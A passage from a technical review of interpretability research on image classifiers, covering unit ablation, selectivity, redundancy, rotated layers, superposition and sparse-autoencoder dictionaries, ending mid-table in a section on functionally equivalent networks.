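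Morcos and colleagues also compared each unit's class selectivity index with the damage caused by removing it. If selective units contribute most to classification, the two should rise together. In the digit network the rank correlation was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. In the ResNet-50, selective channels mattered no more than the others. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding the best input for a single unit, "may be misleading".

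That conclusion applies to selectivity for classes. The researchers did not measure selectivity for features such as wheels or fur, and they acknowledge that the result may not extend to such features. They measured the effect of each removal over all classes together.

### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment and measured the effect on each class separately. One of their networks, an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, had a channel in its fifth convolutional layer whose exemplars all showed beds. Removing that channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Removing another channel, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by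 50 points.

These results agree with those of Morcos and colleagues. Each class has the same number of test photographs, so overall accuracy is the average over the 365 classes. Losses of 23 and 15 points in two classes lower it by 38/365, or about 0.1 points. A unit can therefore matter greatly to two classes and still have little effect on overall accuracy.

For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will be large partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random weighted combinations of the same layer's channels. The worst-affected class then lost less accuracy, which suggests that chance does not explain the whole effect.

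They also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this work using a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one impaired recognition of a given class in the training photographs. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on separate photographs. Network Dissection had labelled the four most important units for "ski resort" as snow, mountain, house and tree.

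| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ski resorts that the network identifies correctly and the share of other scenes that it rejects. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and so does calling every picture a ski resort. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4 per cent means that it recognises about 63 per cent of the ski resorts, and 53.5 per cent means about 7 per cent. The score in the last row is above 50 per cent, so the 20 remaining units must still separate ski resorts from other scenes.

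Average results across all 365 classes were similar to those for ski resorts. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that the classifier relies mostly on a small part of the layer to recognise each class, but weaker evidence that the units' labels are correct. If the "snow" unit responded to any bright ground, removing it would reduce accuracy on "ski resort" just as much. Bau and colleagues started from the units that mattered and then looked up their labels, so someone who starts from a label still has to remove the unit to find out whether it matters.

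### Predicting which units matter

Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units did more damage to the class most affected, and they describe selectivity as a reasonably good predictor of that damage. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, put the correlation at about 0.22 and call it relatively weak. They note that some highly selective units were critical to a class but many were unimportant. "Relatively weak" seems the better description, since a correlation of 0.22 leaves most of the variation in damage unexplained.

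A second test was more favourable. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting weights. They used three copies to fit a simple model that predicts which class removing a unit will harm most, based on how well the unit matches each labelled concept. For units in the other two copies, the model was right 39 per cent of the time. That is far better than picking one of 365 classes at random, but the model was still wrong for most units.

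A unit with a clear meaning, such as one that responds to trees, may matter to many classes without being very selective for any of them. Class selectivity would undervalue such a unit. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes matched labelled concepts more closely than units important to one class or none.

The size of a unit's weights is often a better guide to its importance. Zhou and colleagues added up the absolute values of each unit's weights and found that the total predicted both the overall damage and the damage to the worst-affected class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that a unit's incoming weights indicate its importance. Weight size is therefore one of the best predictors known of whether a unit matters, and it can be measured without exemplars, labels or pictures, but it doesn't show what the unit responds to.

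Amjad and colleagues suspected that comparing units from different layers had hidden a real relationship. In small fully connected networks, they measured each neuron's mutual information with the class, which is how much uncertainty about the class falls when you know whether the neuron is active. If there are two equally common classes, a neuron that is active for exactly one of them has 1 bit of mutual information, while one that is active on a random half of the pictures has none. They removed neurons in order of this measure and averaged the results over 50 training runs for each of two simpler datasets and 35 for CIFAR-10.

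When neurons were ranked across the whole network, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing random ones. When they were ranked within each layer, removing the most informative ones generally did the most harm. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two neurons in the first layer provide 0.1 and 0.2 bits of information, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two neurons in the second layer provide 0.6 and 0.7 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more informative neuron matters more, but across both layers, the more informative neurons seem to matter less. Neurons in the first layer provide little information individually, but the second layer depends on them.

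Amjad and colleagues believe that this reconciles their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. It can only partly do so, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer, and in their convolutional networks it was negative in the early layers and absent in the later ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, is a more likely source of the remaining difference. Morcos's convolutional networks used it, and Amjad's results were less clear for networks that used it.

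In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted a layer's units into four bands by their selectivity for a given class, which is the difference between a unit's mean activation on that class and on others. They then divided each band into four by average activation, giving 16 groups of equal size. They removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all the classes.

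In AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active harmed classification the most. Few other groups had much effect in AlexNet and VGG16, but several did in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. The size of the effect, and where in the network it occurred, varied between classes. For "bookcase", removing one such group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, the drop never exceeded 60 places.

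Hayne and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that identify the class from the activations of one group of units. Probes trained on groups that responded much more to other classes than to the target were accurate, yet removing those groups did little harm. These units carry information about the class that the network does not seem to need. The result about active units is partly expected, though, because zeroing a large activation is a bigger change than zeroing a small one.

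*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network trained only to tell one image from another, without class labels. Switching off groups of units selective for different categories, such as faces or scenes, impaired recognition in different and predictable ways.

### Units that can stand in for each other

Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin of 2a + 2b − 1, where a and b are the activations of two units. On a photograph where both activations are 1, the margin is 3. Removing either unit lowers the margin to 1, which leaves the classification correct, but removing both lowers it to −1 and makes the classification wrong. A researcher who removed one unit at a time and measured only accuracy would find no effect from either unit, even though the network uses both.

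In this case the logits would have given the researcher a warning, since the margin fell from 3 to 1. Sometimes even the logits don't change. Suppose instead that a later layer computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b),

which a single ReLU can do. With a = b = 1 the result is 1. With either unit at zero it is still 1, and with both at zero it is 0. Here no measurement of the output can reveal the role of either unit as long as the other is active.

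Amjad and colleagues found clear signs of such redundancy. In the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, which has 500 neurons, 100 of the most informative were enough for full accuracy, yet they had to remove about 250 of the most informative before the network could no longer classify. They also cite an experiment by Meyes and co-authors on a digit network, in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the combined damage from removing each one separately.

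Training can encourage redundancy. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could cope with this by copying information into several units. In their tests, networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until more units were removed than dropout had switched off at each training step. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct labels. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the fifth convolutional layer of their AlexNet, removing any one of its channels did far less damage to the worst-affected class than it did without dropout.

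A neuron that is not selective for any class can also matter to the classification. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two neurons that are each on for half of the pictures in each class, where a picture belongs to the first class exactly when only one of them is on. The two neurons together determine the class, although neither provides any information about it alone. A selectivity measure would rate both as useless, but a network that relied on them would fail if either were removed.

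Testing every pair would catch many of these cases, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous. Ranking units by their individual effects, as Bau and colleagues did, puts both units of a redundant pair near the bottom. Their experiment partly guards against this, because they also removed the 492 lowest-ranked units together. That would remove both units of any pair among them, and it lowered accuracy on each class by only 3.6 points on average.

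### Contributions instead of activations

Another way to handle redundancy is to calculate how much each unit contributed to the output. In the two-channel example this took one multiplication, and the collar channel contributed −2 to the lead of "cat" over "dog". For a unit with more layers above it, the simplest estimate is its activation h multiplied by the gradient of the output y that we want to explain, h × ∂y/∂h.

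This estimate fails for the function y above. At a = b = 1, a small change in either activation has no effect on y, so both gradients are zero and neither unit seems to contribute. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem. In its simplest form, it raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values, averages each gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the activation. Here, each gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Each unit therefore contributes 0.5, and the two contributions add up to 1, the full change in y.

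In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied a method called CODEC to a ResNet-50. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, they calculated every channel's contribution to the highest logit. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each photograph's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns. These patterns, which they call modes, are sets of channels that tend to contribute together.

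Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so many channels that are active on a photograph contribute little to its classification, and some work against it. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. This link weakened in later layers, where each channel's contributions came closer to being all positive or all negative.

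To test the modes, Melander and colleagues identified those that best matched a class and removed the channels weighted most heavily in those modes. For the black widow spider, removing 2 per cent of a layer's channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes largely intact. When they kept only those channels, the network could still recognise the spider but little else. Across all 1,000 classes, they needed to remove fewer channels to destroy recognition of a class when they chose the channels by contribution rather than by activation. The autoencoder rebuilt contributions and activations about equally well, so a poorer fit to the activations does not explain the difference.

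It is unsurprising that contributions worked better, since they already estimate how much each channel affects the output. The researchers also used the same collection of photographs to learn the modes and to test them. Still, the comparison shows how much can go wrong when people choose units by activation alone. In ViT-B, a vision transformer, choosing by contribution again worked better than by activation, but the removals were less effective than in the convolutional network.

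### Amplifying and removing the same filters

Few studies test the same units in both directions. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) did so for a small convolutional network with 224 channels, or filters, trained on CIFAR-10. They were building a system for looking up facts about a network's parts in plain language, and wanted to check that the filters it returned for a class affected that class.

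Researchers tested all 90 pairings of a true class with a different target class. For each pairing, they took eight filters whose strongest association was with the target and multiplied their activations by 30, 50 or 70. A trial succeeded if the network switched its answer to the target and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1. This happened in 76.3 per cent of 270 trials, compared with 6.7 per cent for eight random filters multiplied by the same factors. When the researchers instead chose the filters most selective for the target, even if some were more strongly associated with another class, the success rate was 58.9 per cent.

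They then set the eight filters selected for each class to zero and tested pictures of that class that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100 to 61.7 per cent, while removing eight random filters lowered it by only 3.6 points. The difference between the two losses grew from 11 points with three filters to 25 with five and 35 with eight, so classification depended on a group of filters. For deer, the difference with eight filters was less than 5 points. The paper's text gives 100 test pictures per class, but one of its tables gives 1,000. The figure of 100 is more plausible, because the test set has only 1,000 pictures of each class, and using them all would require the network to have classified every one correctly.

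The random filters are an important control because they show that disturbing any eight filters is not enough to produce the effect. But the two groups match only in number. Filters selective for a class are usually more active on its pictures, so setting them to zero removes more activation. A stricter control would use other filters that are equally active. Scaling by factors of 30 to 70 also takes the network far outside its normal range. The 76 per cent result shows that these filters can force an answer, but the removal experiment is better evidence that the network relies on them for ordinary pictures.

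### A score with four parts

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, proposes judging a unit on several kinds of evidence at once. The score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- selectivity, which measures how well the unit's activation separates pictures of its supposed concept from other pictures;
- causal impact, which measures how much the network's output changes when the unit is set to zero or doubled;
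- robustness, which measures how stable the activation is when someone adds noise to the picture, shuffles parts of it or makes small malicious changes;
- human consistency, which is the share of the unit's strongly activating and synthetic pictures in which people recognise the concept.

Bocini tested the score on ten of the 2,560 channels in the last convolutional block of a version of CLIP. All ten had selectivity scores between 0.999 and 1.000, but their causal impact ranged from 0.08 for a channel associated with mushrooms to 0.31 for one associated with fashion models. The channel for puppies had perfect selectivity but a human consistency of only 0.20. Bocini argues that selectivity alone does not reveal such differences.

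The sample is too small and too uniform to show much more than that. Bocini chose the ten units for their high selectivity, so selectivity varied little among them and could hardly have predicted anything. The average of selectivity and the other two automatic measures had a rank correlation of 0.33 with human consistency, but with only ten units, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.35). Bocini also describes the unit for Arabic script as having no causal impact, but the table in the thesis gives it a value of 0.207, higher than for six of the other nine units.

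The causal part is also limited because its score measures only how far changing a unit moves the list of 640 numbers that this version of CLIP produces for a picture. CLIP classifies the picture by comparing this list with the lists for different captions and picking the closest caption. The closest caption may stay the same after a large move and change after a smaller one in a different direction. To find out whether any of the ten units affects a classification, someone would have to compare the chosen captions before and after each change.

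## Single units compared with combinations of units

Nearly all the methods described so far examine one unit at a time. But the next layer takes weighted sums of units, so a weighted sum may be better to interpret than a single unit. A direction is one such sum, written as a list of its weights. If two units have activations of 3 and 1, the direction (0.8, 0.6) has a value of 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. The first unit on its own is the direction (1, 0). A layer of 256 units has 256 directions that are single units and infinitely many others. Researchers who study only single units need some reason to think that those directions are special.

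### Random directions and rotated layers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that meaning lies in a layer's activations as a whole and not in its individual units. They collected the images that most activated single units, then those with the highest values along random directions in the same layer, each of which is a combination of units. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for random directions in an AlexNet also seemed to share a theme.

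Their evidence was rows of pictures that they judged by eye. Such rows can be expected to look coherent for almost any direction, because a trained layer tends to give similar activations to similar pictures. If one husky has an extreme value along some direction, other huskies probably do too. This weakens the case for random directions, but it also makes coherent rows weak evidence that a single unit is special.

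In 2017, Bau and colleagues rotated the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, replacing its 256 units with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. They then ran Network Dissection on each direction as if it were a unit, and the number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations, which left the directions closer to the original units, reduced the number by less.

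The rotation doesn't affect accuracy because the rest of the network can undo it. Let f(x) be the layer's activations, g the later layers and Q the rotation. The rotated activations are r = Qf(x). Since Qᵀ reverses Q, g(Qᵀr) equals the original output, g(f(x)).

In the two-channel classifier from the beginning, a rotation could replace the two units with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The activations change from 3 and 1 to 3 and −1, the cat weights from (2, −1) to (1, −2), and the dog weights from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5). The cat logit is still 1 × 3 + (−2) × (−1) = 5, and the dog logit is still 1 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if one has many more units that match named concepts.

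Nothing in the loss rewards units that respond to nameable features, so it is odd that training should favour them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a common explanation, which is that functions such as the ReLU act on each unit separately. A ReLU applied to rotated activations would turn any negative values into 0 and lose information that the original units keep. The choice of directions therefore affects the computation, even though anyone can rotate the resulting activations afterwards.

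The rotation experiment refutes the claim that units are no better than random directions, at least for the concepts in Broden. It does not show that units are the best directions, because a random direction mixes all 256 units, whereas a pattern that the network uses might involve only three or four.

### Three patterns in two units

Many units are polysemantic, and superposition is one explanation. Klindt and colleagues reason that natural images probably contain more patterns worth representing than a layer has units, so some patterns have to share units.

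Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three patterns. Fur has the direction (1, 0), wheels have (0, 1) and water has (0.8, 0.6). To test for one pattern, a filter in the next layer uses that pattern's direction as its weights.

| Picture contains | First unit | Second unit | Reading for fur | Reading for wheels | Reading for water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
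| Wheels | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Water | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Fur and wheels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The readings for absent patterns are called interference. The next layer can remove most of it with a bias of −0.8 and a ReLU. In the first three rows, this leaves a reading of 0.2 for the pattern in the picture and 0 for the other two. But in the last row, it leaves 0.2 for fur, 0.2 for wheels and 0.6 for water, so a picture of a dog beside a bicycle produces a water reading three times as high as a picture of water does. The arrangement works well only if fur and wheels rarely appear together.

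The first unit here is polysemantic, with an activation of 1 for fur and 0.8 for water. The nine images that activate it most strongly could all show fur, so a researcher would label it "fur". Setting the unit to zero would then make the classifier worse at recognising water, for no apparent reason.

If patterns share units, some combinations of units should be easier to interpret than the units themselves. Klindt and colleagues looked for such combinations in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used the K-means algorithm to cluster the layer's activations and treated each cluster's centre as a direction. They then used an automatic measure of visual similarity to score each direction by how alike the five images that activated it most strongly were. The 256 cluster directions scored higher than the 256 units. The cluster directions again scored higher when the researchers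 repeated the search using only the better-scoring half of the units.

The cluster centres have a built-in advantage, since each is an average of similar activations and is likely to pick out similar pictures. A better score for combinations also doesn't prove superposition. A network could spread ten patterns across 256 units even though it has enough units to give each pattern its own, and combinations would still be easier to interpret than single units.

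### Learning a dictionary

K-means is one of several ways to learn a dictionary from a layer's activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, describe them all with one formula. Let A be a table of activations with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. The aim is to find a dictionary D and a table of codes Z such that

A ≈ ZDᵀ.

Each column of D is a direction in the layer, called an element, and each row of Z records how much of each element one picture contains. K-means limits each picture to a single element, while principal component analysis requires the elements to be at right angles to one another.

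Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either table. The researcher supplies the activations and the number of elements, and the algorithm searches for the D and Z that minimise ‖A − ZDᵀ‖, the overall size of the errors. Because elements can add but not cancel, they often correspond to recognisable parts. With the three patterns above as the dictionary, a picture with activations of 1.6 and 1.2 contains 2 units of water and nothing else.

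A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns to compute the codes. For a list of activations x, it calculates

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

The codes are z, the columns of W₂ are the dictionary elements, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the mean squared difference between x̂ and x, plus a penalty of λ times the average code. The penalty pushes most codes to zero. A TopK SAE instead keeps only a fixed number of the largest codes.

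In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, a typical example, Sharma (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft into 70 families. The network's last convolutional stage produces 768 numbers at each of 49 positions. The SAE, trained with a sparsity weight of λ = 0.01, represents each list of 768 numbers as a combination of elements from a dictionary of 8,192.

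SAEs suit large networks because they learn from small batches of data. In tests on four large vision models, Fel, Lubana and their co-authors found that SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than versions of NMF with the same number of active elements.

A description can reconstruct the activations perfectly with small codes and still be wrong. The picture of the dog beside the bicycle has activations of 1 and 1. One exact description is 1 unit of fur and 1 of wheels, with codes adding up to 2. Another is 1.25 units of water and 0.25 of wheels, which gives (1, 0.75) + (0, 0.25) = (1, 1), with codes adding up to only 1.5. Both use two elements, but the second has a lower penalty, even though it describes the picture as mostly water and the picture contains none.

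### Whether people find dictionary elements clearer

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared units with dictionary elements by giving people the two-choice task, with exemplars as the reference pictures. The paper's 2026 revision reports three experiments with 481 participants in total, of whom 392 passed the attention and practice checks. Each participant saw either units or dictionary elements and answered 40 questions, each about a different unit or element.

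The researchers chose 80 units from ResNet50 and 80 from VGG16, spread over many layers. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used NMF to learn ten dictionary elements from the whole layer's activations on those images. They then paired the unit with the element that was most often the strongest of the ten.

They also used activations multiplied by gradients to check that the elements matter to the classifier. The elements' effect did not differ significantly from that of their paired units in ResNet50, and was slightly larger in VGG16.

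The first experiment used the standard task and showed that participants could answer correctly without working out what a unit responds to. For example, if all the strong reference pictures show fish and all the weak ones show dogs, a participant can pick the fish without noticing that the unit responds to scales. In one question, it was easier to see that the pattern had nothing to do with monkeys than to work out what it was. The other two experiments therefore used weak reference pictures from the same ImageNet categories as the strong ones. Where there were not enough, the researchers used broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. This gave them enough pictures for all but one unit, which they dropped. After looking through the questions, they judged that matching the categories had only partly solved the problem.

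| Experiment | Participants who passed | Correct with units | Correct with dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard task | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary elements did better than units in all three experiments, by 4 to 9 percentage points. With matched categories, accuracy for dictionary elements rose with layer depth, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. The correlations for units were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Dictionaries therefore helped most in the later layers, where units are supposed to represent objects and their parts.

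The choice between units and elements also changed which network looked easier to interpret. The two networks did not differ significantly on single units, but ResNet50 did better than VGG16 on dictionary elements, by 85.1 to 81.5 per cent. The automated score that Zimmermann and colleagues calculated for single units in 2024 was higher for VGG16, at 89.3 per cent, than for ResNet50, at 87.4 per cent.

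Colin and colleagues attribute the reversal to superposition. They measured how concentrated each dictionary element was in a single unit, on a scale where 1 means it lies entirely in one unit and 0 means it is spread equally across all units. In the example with three patterns, fur scores 1 and water scores 0.03. The elements averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. If ResNet50 spreads its patterns over more units, inspecting single units will make it seem harder to interpret than it is.

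That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a small difference between two networks that also differ in many other ways. The evidence that ResNet50 does better with dictionary elements is also not very strong. The reported p-value of 0.016 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

The comparison also favours the elements somewhat, because each was the most prominent of ten that NMF had fitted to a unit's own strongest images, while the units weren't selected in a similar way. This is a fair way to test whether a unit's response contains a clearer pattern, as Colin and colleagues wanted to do. It doesn't show whether all the elements of a dictionary learned from a whole layer would be equally clear, which they leave to future work. A correct answer also has the same limited meaning as in earlier two-choice experiments, because the new photographs again come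 from the extremes.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

A layer's units are fixed once the network is trained, but its dictionary also depends on how it is learned. Fel, Lubana and their co-authors trained SAEs four times on the same activations of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer, changing only the random seed. They paired the dictionary directions from different runs to match as closely as possible, then averaged the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For TopK SAEs, the average was about 0.5.

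They take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the elements survived and the other half were new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every element had moved by 60 degrees, in which case none would have survived. Older methods such as NMF were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Colin and colleagues chose NMF partly for its stability.

Fel and his co-authors proposed a remedy, the archetypal SAE, in which every dictionary element must be a weighted average of real activations. They reported that its dictionaries were about as stable as those from the older methods. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that this stability came from how the dictionaries were initialised. Every run began with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the dictionaries were identical before training.

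In tests on a language model, Brzozowski and Chung gave each run a different random start. The archetypal dictionaries ended up further apart than ordinary ones, with an average distance (1 minus the cosine) of about 0.35 compared with 0.17. They also found that cosines can exaggerate agreement when all activations share a large average. The cluster centres for DINOv2 had an average cosine of 0.30 with one another, which fell to about zero after subtracting the mean activation. The criticism of the shared start also applies to vision models because it concerns the design of the comparison, but the result with random starts might not apply to them.

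Two elements can have the same direction and still be active on different parts of a picture. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each is removed. Li removed an element from one SAE, restored the network, and removed the matching element from an SAE with another seed. If δ is the first change in the network's output and δ′ the second, the error is

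ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

and a pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, if the first removal changes the output by (2, 0) and the second by (1, 0), the error is 1/4 and the pair just passes. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, both vision transformers that produce general descriptions of a picture rather than a class.

| Layer | Elements in each SAE | Pairs that pass | Elements that pass in all four other SAEs |
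|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

When Li matched elements with SAEs whose directions stayed random, no pair passed, so even 12 per cent is far more than chance. The share of passing pairs seems to depend heavily on the number of elements. In layer 11 of DINOv2, doubling the number to 6,144 reduced the share from 70 to about 41 per cent, although Li had used that larger version to develop the test.

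One possible explanation for the failures is that an element in one SAE corresponds to several in another. Li replaced each matched element with a group of up to eight, but this raised the number of passing pairs in the smaller DINOv2 dictionary only from 1,790 to 1,795 out of 2,560. Using a weighted sum of all the other SAE's elements raised it to 1,852. Most of the failed elements therefore have no close equivalent in the other dictionary, whether single or combined. A researcher who names an element from one run can't assume it belongs to the network until it has reappeared in other runs.

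### Changing elements and watching the output

Researchers usually name dictionary elements from their exemplars, which raises the same doubts as naming units that way. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of elements that are most strongly activated by almost identical images but seem to represent different things, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. To tell such elements apart, the researchers raise or lower one element in a vision transformer and use a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. Raising an element whose exemplars showed birds with pale tails made the tail whiter, which ruled out the possibility that the element represented the bird's pose.

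They then asked GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can also read images, which of two similar photographs activated an element more. For bird photographs and the network DINOv3, the language model was right 66 per cent of the time with strong exemplars alone. Adding weak exemplars raised this to 73 per cent, and adding the altered pictures raised it to 75 per cent. The altered pictures improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, by at most 2 percentage points.

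The interventions were also imprecise. Changing an element of this kind moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64 per cent of the time, while an unrelated change would presumably do so about half the time. As with generators for synthetic pictures, it's hard to know how much of a visible change comes from the decoder.

Vision transformers add a further difficulty because information passes between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the patches where an element is most active are often not the ones that cause its activation. One element in CLIP's vision transformer, active on roaring faces, seemed to respond to open mouths, but its activation also depended on the eyes and nose.

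None of this shows whether the classifier uses the element. A dictionary has to reconstruct all of a layer's large activations, including those that don't affect the answer. In the rotated version of the two-channel classifier, the direction (0.8, 0.6) has a weight of 1 for both cat and dog, so removing it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A good dictionary might well include this direction anyway, because it accounts for nine tenths of the squared size of the activations.

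Sharma found that the aircraft SAE accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variance in activations, but that the elements tested had little effect on the classifier's output. Sharma picked eight elements with recognisable themes, such as landing gear and cabin windows, and set each to zero at all 49 positions in the images containing the 50 patches that activated it most strongly. The correct class's logit fell by an average of 0.1, and none of the classifier's answers changed. Removing random elements had almost no effect, so the chosen ones did contribute something.

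Blurring the part of the picture around an element's strongest patch lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed 22 per cent of the answers, compared with 4.5 per cent for a random part of the same size. The elements' strongest patches were therefore in parts of the picture that matter. But blurring removes everything the network could detect there, so most of its effect may come from other elements. Eight hand-picked elements out of 8,192 are also too few to show what is typical.

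*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) reports a much larger effect with a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Flovik found the element most strongly associated with churches and reduced the final layer's weights on the units that make it up. Accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, with little effect on the other classes. The method also worked on a vision transformer.

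The two studies differ in how they removed an element, as well as in the difficulty of their classes. Sharma removed exactly the amount of the element that was present, whereas Flovik multiplied each weight by max(0, 1 − α|c|), where c is the element's share of that unit and α is a strength that the researcher chooses. For the element (0.8, 0.6) and α = 1, this reduces the two weights to 20 and 40 per cent of their original values, which also weakens any other pattern that uses those units. Flovik's edit therefore shows that the classifier needs those units to recognise churches, but not that it uses them in the combination that the SAE found.

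Flovik also suppressed an element that was active on tower-like shapes in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, perhaps because churches have other distinctive features, such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, although the images that activated the element most strongly gave no reason to expect this.

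## Networks with equal accuracy and different internal activations

Retraining an image classifier from a different random seed changes its units, often with almost no effect on accuracy. A researcher who has worked out what a unit does in one classifier therefore can't assume that another equally accurate classifier contains such a unit.

### Changes that leave every output the same

Some differences between networks are trivial, such as the order of channels in a layer. Swapping two channels, along with the weights that the next layer applies to them, leaves every logit the same. A layer of 256 units can be ordered in more than 10^500 ways, so channel 12 in one network has no particular connection with channel 12 in another.

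Rescaling a unit can also leave the outputs unchanged. In the two-channel classifier from the beginning, the ear channel has an activation of 3 and weights of 2 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 raises the activation to 30, because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 gives 0.2 and 0.05, so the channel still adds 6 to the cat logit and 1.5 to the dog logit. Its exemplars and the effect of removing it also stay the same, but someone looking for the most active channel in a layer may now pick a different one.

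*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes two further changes of this kind. The first adds a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Such a unit could detect dogs' faces perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output. The second copies a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. Removing one copy then changes the next layer's input half as much as removing the original unit would have.

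### Two ways to compute |x|

Reordering and rescaling don't affect what each unit responds to, but other changes do. Suppose that a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs its absolute value. It can do so with two ReLU units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Another network can use

|x| = ReLU(1 − x) + 2 ReLU(x) − 1.

For a negative x, the second formula gives (1 − x) + 0 − 1 = −x, and for a positive x it gives (1 − x) + 2x − 1 = x, so the two networks give the same output everywhere on this range. Both contain the unit ReLU(x), but with different outgoing weights, and their other units differ.

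| Input x | ReLU(x), in both networks | ReLU(−x), first network only | ReLU(1 − x), second network only | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
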